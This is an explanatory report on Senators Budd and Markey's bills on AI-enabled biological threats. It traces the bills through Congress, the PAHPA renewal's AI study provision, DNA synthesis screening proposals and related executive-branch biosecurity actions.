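- **Modified germs:** Tools might predict some features linked to how severe a disease would be, but poor data and the complexity of biology limited them.
- **Entirely new viruses:** No available tool could design one, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train such a tool.

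The committee also found that AI does not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical organism. It said better automated laboratories might make this step easier in the future.

These findings date from March 2025, and the committee did not expect them to last. It recommended an "if-then" strategy in which officials watch for specific new datasets and abilities, then reassess the risk when one appears. Budd's strategy bill has no such trigger for reassessment. The committee also recommended that the Defense Department and the federal AI Safety Institute do this work, while Budd's bill would rely on HHS.

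### Whether the threat was overstated

Skeptics had questioned the toxic-compound study before Budd's office cited it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought restrictions on the software could be premature without proof that it made weapons easier to develop. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist von Csefalvay (2022) dismissed the "unreasonable spectre" of AI inventing chemical weapons when so many already existed.

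Later evidence mostly supports the skeptics' view of the 2023 chatbots. In a 2024 RAND study, teams planning a biological attack did no better with AI and the internet than with the internet alone. If the much stronger models of mid-2025 gave beginners only modest help in a laboratory, the 2023 chatbots probably gave them little. Budd's office went beyond the evidence when it said chatbots could help untrained people "develop" viruses.

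Those who want to prepare now worry more about where the technology is going. Jia, Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is poor protection. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* that abilities once confined to government weapons programs are spreading to new actors. They want the country to invest in detecting, responding to and withstanding an attack.

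The argument for preparing before there is proof is largely about timing. Hong and colleagues tested the leading models of mid-2025 and published their results in February 2026. By that November, SecureBio and RAND were reporting that newer models no longer made some of the same errors. A government that waits for conclusive trials will always be acting on evidence about older models, and public health defenses take time to build.

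Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection applies less to Budd and Markey's bills than to limits on software, and a good assessment could provide the evidence she found missing. The main drawback would be the demand on officials' time, which HHS could otherwise use to address threats it already understands better.

### The response in 2023

Markey argued for acting early because the federal government "has fallen behind before" on the risks of new technology, and he said Americans could face the consequences for decades if it did so again (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023). A month before introducing the bills, he and Senator Gary Peters asked the head of GAO for a detailed assessment of the harms of generative AI.

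Four organizations endorsed the risk-assessment bill: the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Federation of American Scientists, the Institute for Progress and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Markey's release listed no endorsements for the strategy bill, which the senators later reintroduced.

The bills drew little wider response. FedScoop's *Senators propose new bipartisan AI legislation focused on national health security* described them and quoted the two senators. Burgan's article for the government technology site MeriTalk was much the same and mentioned the Johns Hopkins endorsement. Neither article quoted a critic or examined the studies behind the bills. In 2025, Budd's office repeated the wrong date for the toxic-compound study, and so did Tampa Free Press' *North Carolina, Massachusetts Lawmakers Intro Bill To Address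 Biological, Chemical Weapons*.

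## What happened to the proposals in Congress

Congress has passed neither of Budd and Markey's bills. In 2023 the HELP Committee approved a bill to renew PAHPA that included a related proposal for a study of AI threats, but the bill never became law.

### The 2023 bills

Budd introduced the strategy bill on July 18, 2023. Senator Edward Markey announced the risk-assessment bill the same day, although its official date is July 19. The Senate sent the two bills to the HELP Committee, where both senators then had seats. The bill-tracking site LegiList shows no action on either bill after those referrals.

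In the House, Democrat Anna Eshoo of California and Republican Dan Crenshaw of Texas led H.R. 4704, a companion to the risk-assessment bill. AIP's bill tracker lists it under that number, with three Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. Akin Gump incorrectly gave the number as H.R. 4702.

A renewal of PAHPA was a possible faster route for the senators' proposals. The 2006 law was due to expire on September 30, 2023, according to the National Association of Counties' *Senate HELP and House Energy and Commerce pass PAHPA reauthorizations* (2023). On July 20, two days after Budd introduced his bill, the HELP Committee marked up S. 2333, a renewal sponsored by committee chair Bernie Sanders, top Republican Bill Cassidy, and two other senators.

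The committee approved S. 2333 by 17 votes to 3. Rand Paul, Mike Braun and Tommy Tuberville voted no and Markwayne Mullin voted present, according to States Newsroom's *Preparation for pandemics, natural disasters updated in bill passed by U.S. Senate* (2023). Those 21 votes account for the whole committee, since it split 10 to 11 on another question at the same markup (Axios, 2023). Budd must therefore have been one of the 17 in favor.

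The renewal would have changed both ASPR's duties and the National Health Security Strategy, so it was a natural place for the senators' text. But the Senate HELP Committee's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act* doesn't mention AI in its summary of those changes. The committee dealt with AI separately, in section 407.

### The AI study in section 407

Section 407 would have given HHS 45 days to seek a contract with the National Academies for a study of how AI could make the country's health security more vulnerable. The U.S. Senate (2023) text covers the "current or prospective use or misuse" of AI, including open-source models. The study would have had to:

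- assess risks related to developing, enhancing or protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- describe what HHS and other agencies were responsible for, what they could do and what they were already doing
- identify gaps and recommend improvements

The National Academies would have had two years from signing the contract to report to the HELP Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. HHS would then have had a year to tell the same committees what it had done to reduce and monitor the risks.

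Section 407 would therefore have given Congress written findings by a set date, which the risk-assessment bill would not guarantee. It also covered more kinds of weapon than either of the senators' bills. Its reference to "use" as well as "misuse" could include accidents, which the strategy bill does not explicitly cover.

Section 407 also called for outside experts to study the danger before HHS responded, a sequence the senators' two bills would not have guaranteed. HHS could have rejected the experts' recommendations, but it would have had to account for its response.

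Section 407's drawback was that it would have been slower than the strategy bill. If both had become law on September 30, 2023, HHS would have owed Congress its strategy by March 28, 2024. Under section 407, even if HHS had signed a contract on the 45th day, the study could have arrived as late as November 2025 and HHS's own report as late as November 2026. By then much of the study would have described outdated AI models.

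Budd may have had some influence on section 407, but there is no good evidence that he wrote it. An earlier staff draft, the Senate HELP Committee's *2023 Reauthorization of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2023), had four sections on biosecurity and none on AI. Section 407 was in S. 2333 from its introduction on July 18, the same day Budd introduced the strategy bill. Like the risk-assessment bill, section 407 singled out open-source models and large language models. That similarity could reflect discussions among committee members or just common concerns in 2023. The committee's summary doesn't credit any senator with the section.

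S. 2333 also covered the sale of synthetic DNA, which neither of the senators' bills addresses directly. Section 405 would have had HHS update its 2010 guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA, recommending ways to screen orders for dangerous sequences, verify customers, keep records and build safeguards into the machines that make DNA. HHS would also have kept a list of sequences of concern. Because the guidance would only have made recommendations, a company could still have sold DNA without screening the order.

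### Budd's amendments

The committee adopted two amendments to S. 2333, and Budd was a sponsor of both. Neither was about AI.

Budd and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, proposed changes to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of vaccines, drugs and protective equipment. The changes carried out GAO recommendations, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *House and Senate Committees Approve PAHPA Reauthorization Bills* (2023). The version Budd filed, the U.S. Senate's *Budd Amendment #1* (2023), would have required HHS to rank its goals for the stockpile and choose metrics for judging whether it met them. The strategy bill would also require goals and metrics.

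Budd and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a program at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to prepare for emerging pathogens. Hickenlooper said a dedicated team could evaluate medical countermeasures faster in a pandemic. Cassidy objected that the FDA already had an office for emerging threats and might not need Congress to create a program, States Newsroom reported. Faster reviews could help in any outbreak that required new drugs or vaccines, including one caused by an engineered virus.

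The committee rejected a third amendment, from Braun and Budd, that would have barred HHS from declaring gun violence a public health emergency.

### The December 2024 spending package

S. 2333 reached the Senate's calendar on September 6, 2023, but the Senate never voted on it.

The renewal had another chance in December 2024, when congressional leaders included a version in a large spending package. The package would also have kept the government open, paid for disaster relief and enacted many unrelated measures. The table of contents of the December 17 draft (U.S. Congress, 2024) lists a full title on pandemic preparedness. Several ideas from S. 2333 appeared as separate sections, including state medical stockpiles, wastewater monitoring and a National Academies study of prizes for drug development.

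Neither the AI study nor the guidance on synthetic DNA remained as a separate section. A clause on AI could have been part of another section, such as the one updating the National Health Security Strategy. The drafters may have considered the AI study redundant because the National Academies were already close to finishing one that began with President Biden's executive order.

Congress abandoned the package within days, after President-elect Trump opposed it. On December 20 it passed a much smaller bill, which Biden signed the next day, according to AAMC's *Continuing Resolution Extends Government Funding and Health Provisions*. The new law extended only some PAHPA authorities, and only until March 31, 2025, according to *December* (2024), a funding update from the state health officials' association, ASTHO. It did not include the longer renewal sought for major programs that support hospitals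 and state health departments.

All the 2023 bills died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The strategy bill's return

On February 10, 2025, Budd reintroduced the strategy bill as S. 501, with the same requirements. Markey was its only original cosponsor. Budd's press release covered only this bill, and neither senator appears to have reintroduced the risk-assessment bill.

S. 501 went to the HELP Committee, and as of May 2026 that referral was still its last recorded action, according to LegiList. Its prospects were poor from the start because Budd had just left the committee and Markey was in the minority.

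Congress also had not renewed PAHPA. On November 24, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a new bill in the House to renew it. In *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026), published by Trahan's office, Trahan cited measles and flu. Dunn cited Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia, and Iran's nuclear ambitions.

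Neither sponsor mentioned AI in those statements, though the bill could still contain an AI provision. The sponsors introduced the bill less than six weeks before the end of the Congress, which left little time for committee work.

### Other bills on AI and biology

By 2026 AI companies were asking Congress for more than S. 501 would provide. In June, company leaders including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed a letter on biological weapons, asking Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and keep sales records, Fortune (2026) reported. Some sellers already screen voluntarily, but a buyer they turn away can look for a seller that does not.

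On September 15, OpenAI endorsed several bipartisan bills that it said would help prevent AI from worsening the threat of biological weapons. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) lists the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act, but not S. 501.

The first two bills would mostly make biological data more useful. The Web of Biological Data Act would have the Energy Department create a single point of entry where researchers could find high-quality biological data, according to the *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created to advise it. The second bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for making biological data usable in AI models and set minimum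 requirements for some federally funded research, according to NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026). Budd's own Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act takes a similar approach to government data in general.

Better data might not reduce the danger. Researchers could use it to develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, and a central entry point might make it easier to control access to sensitive files. But the National Academies found that a lack of suitable data is one of the obstacles to designing viruses with AI, so a program that makes biological data easier for AI to use would need to consider which data to leave out.

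OpenAI also supported a provision of the FRONTIER Act that would require leading AI companies to have independent evaluators assess the safety of their models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A separate proposal from September 2025 would create a program at the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI (AIP, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*).

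Unlike S. 501, the audit provision and the screening proposal would impose duties on private companies. Those duties might prevent an attack, while S. 501 would be most useful if they failed and hospitals and laboratories had to deal with an outbreak. Congress could pass all three without much overlap.

Some of the other proposals also had stronger political backing. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act was the last of several bills meant to enact four priorities that NSCEB shared with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to ECO Magazine's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act Introduced to Support US Leadership*. The article also names the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act and two bills from Senator Todd Young, but not S. 501.

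### Action by the executive branch

The executive branch can do much of what Budd and Markey proposed without a new law. The clearest example is the National Academies study, which was published in March 2025, eight months before the latest date a section 407 study might have been delivered in the example above.

But a president can also undo such work. About 30 people worked on a White House biosecurity team at the end of Biden's term, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The Trump administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. The administration also revoked Biden's AI order and closed the White House pandemic office, which it reopened in the spring of 2026 after an Ebola outbreak.

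The administration also cast doubt on a 2024 policy that required sellers of certain genetic material to screen their customers. Trump asked for a revised policy by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year later.

By August 2026 the White House was rebuilding some of this work. Politico reported that the administration was starting an initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official, and OpenAI had briefed the White House and about half a dozen agencies on biological risks. A White House official told the Post that the administration had been developing policy for more than a year and that its commitment was "clear and ongoing".

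The new initiative could produce a plan much like the one S. 501 would require. The advantage of a law is that a president could not simply revoke it. HHS could still miss the deadline, as the White House did with its screening policy.

### The end of this Congress

S. 501 will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. The bill has no recorded committee action and only a few weeks left, so it would almost certainly have to become part of a larger bill to pass. The Trahan-Dunn renewal and the other unpassed bills face the same deadline.

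Budd's term runs until January 2029, so he can reintroduce the strategy bill. He would be in the minority, and a Democrat will chair the HELP Committee. If Congress still has not renewed PAHPA, adding the text to the renewal bill may be more practical than trying to pass it alone.
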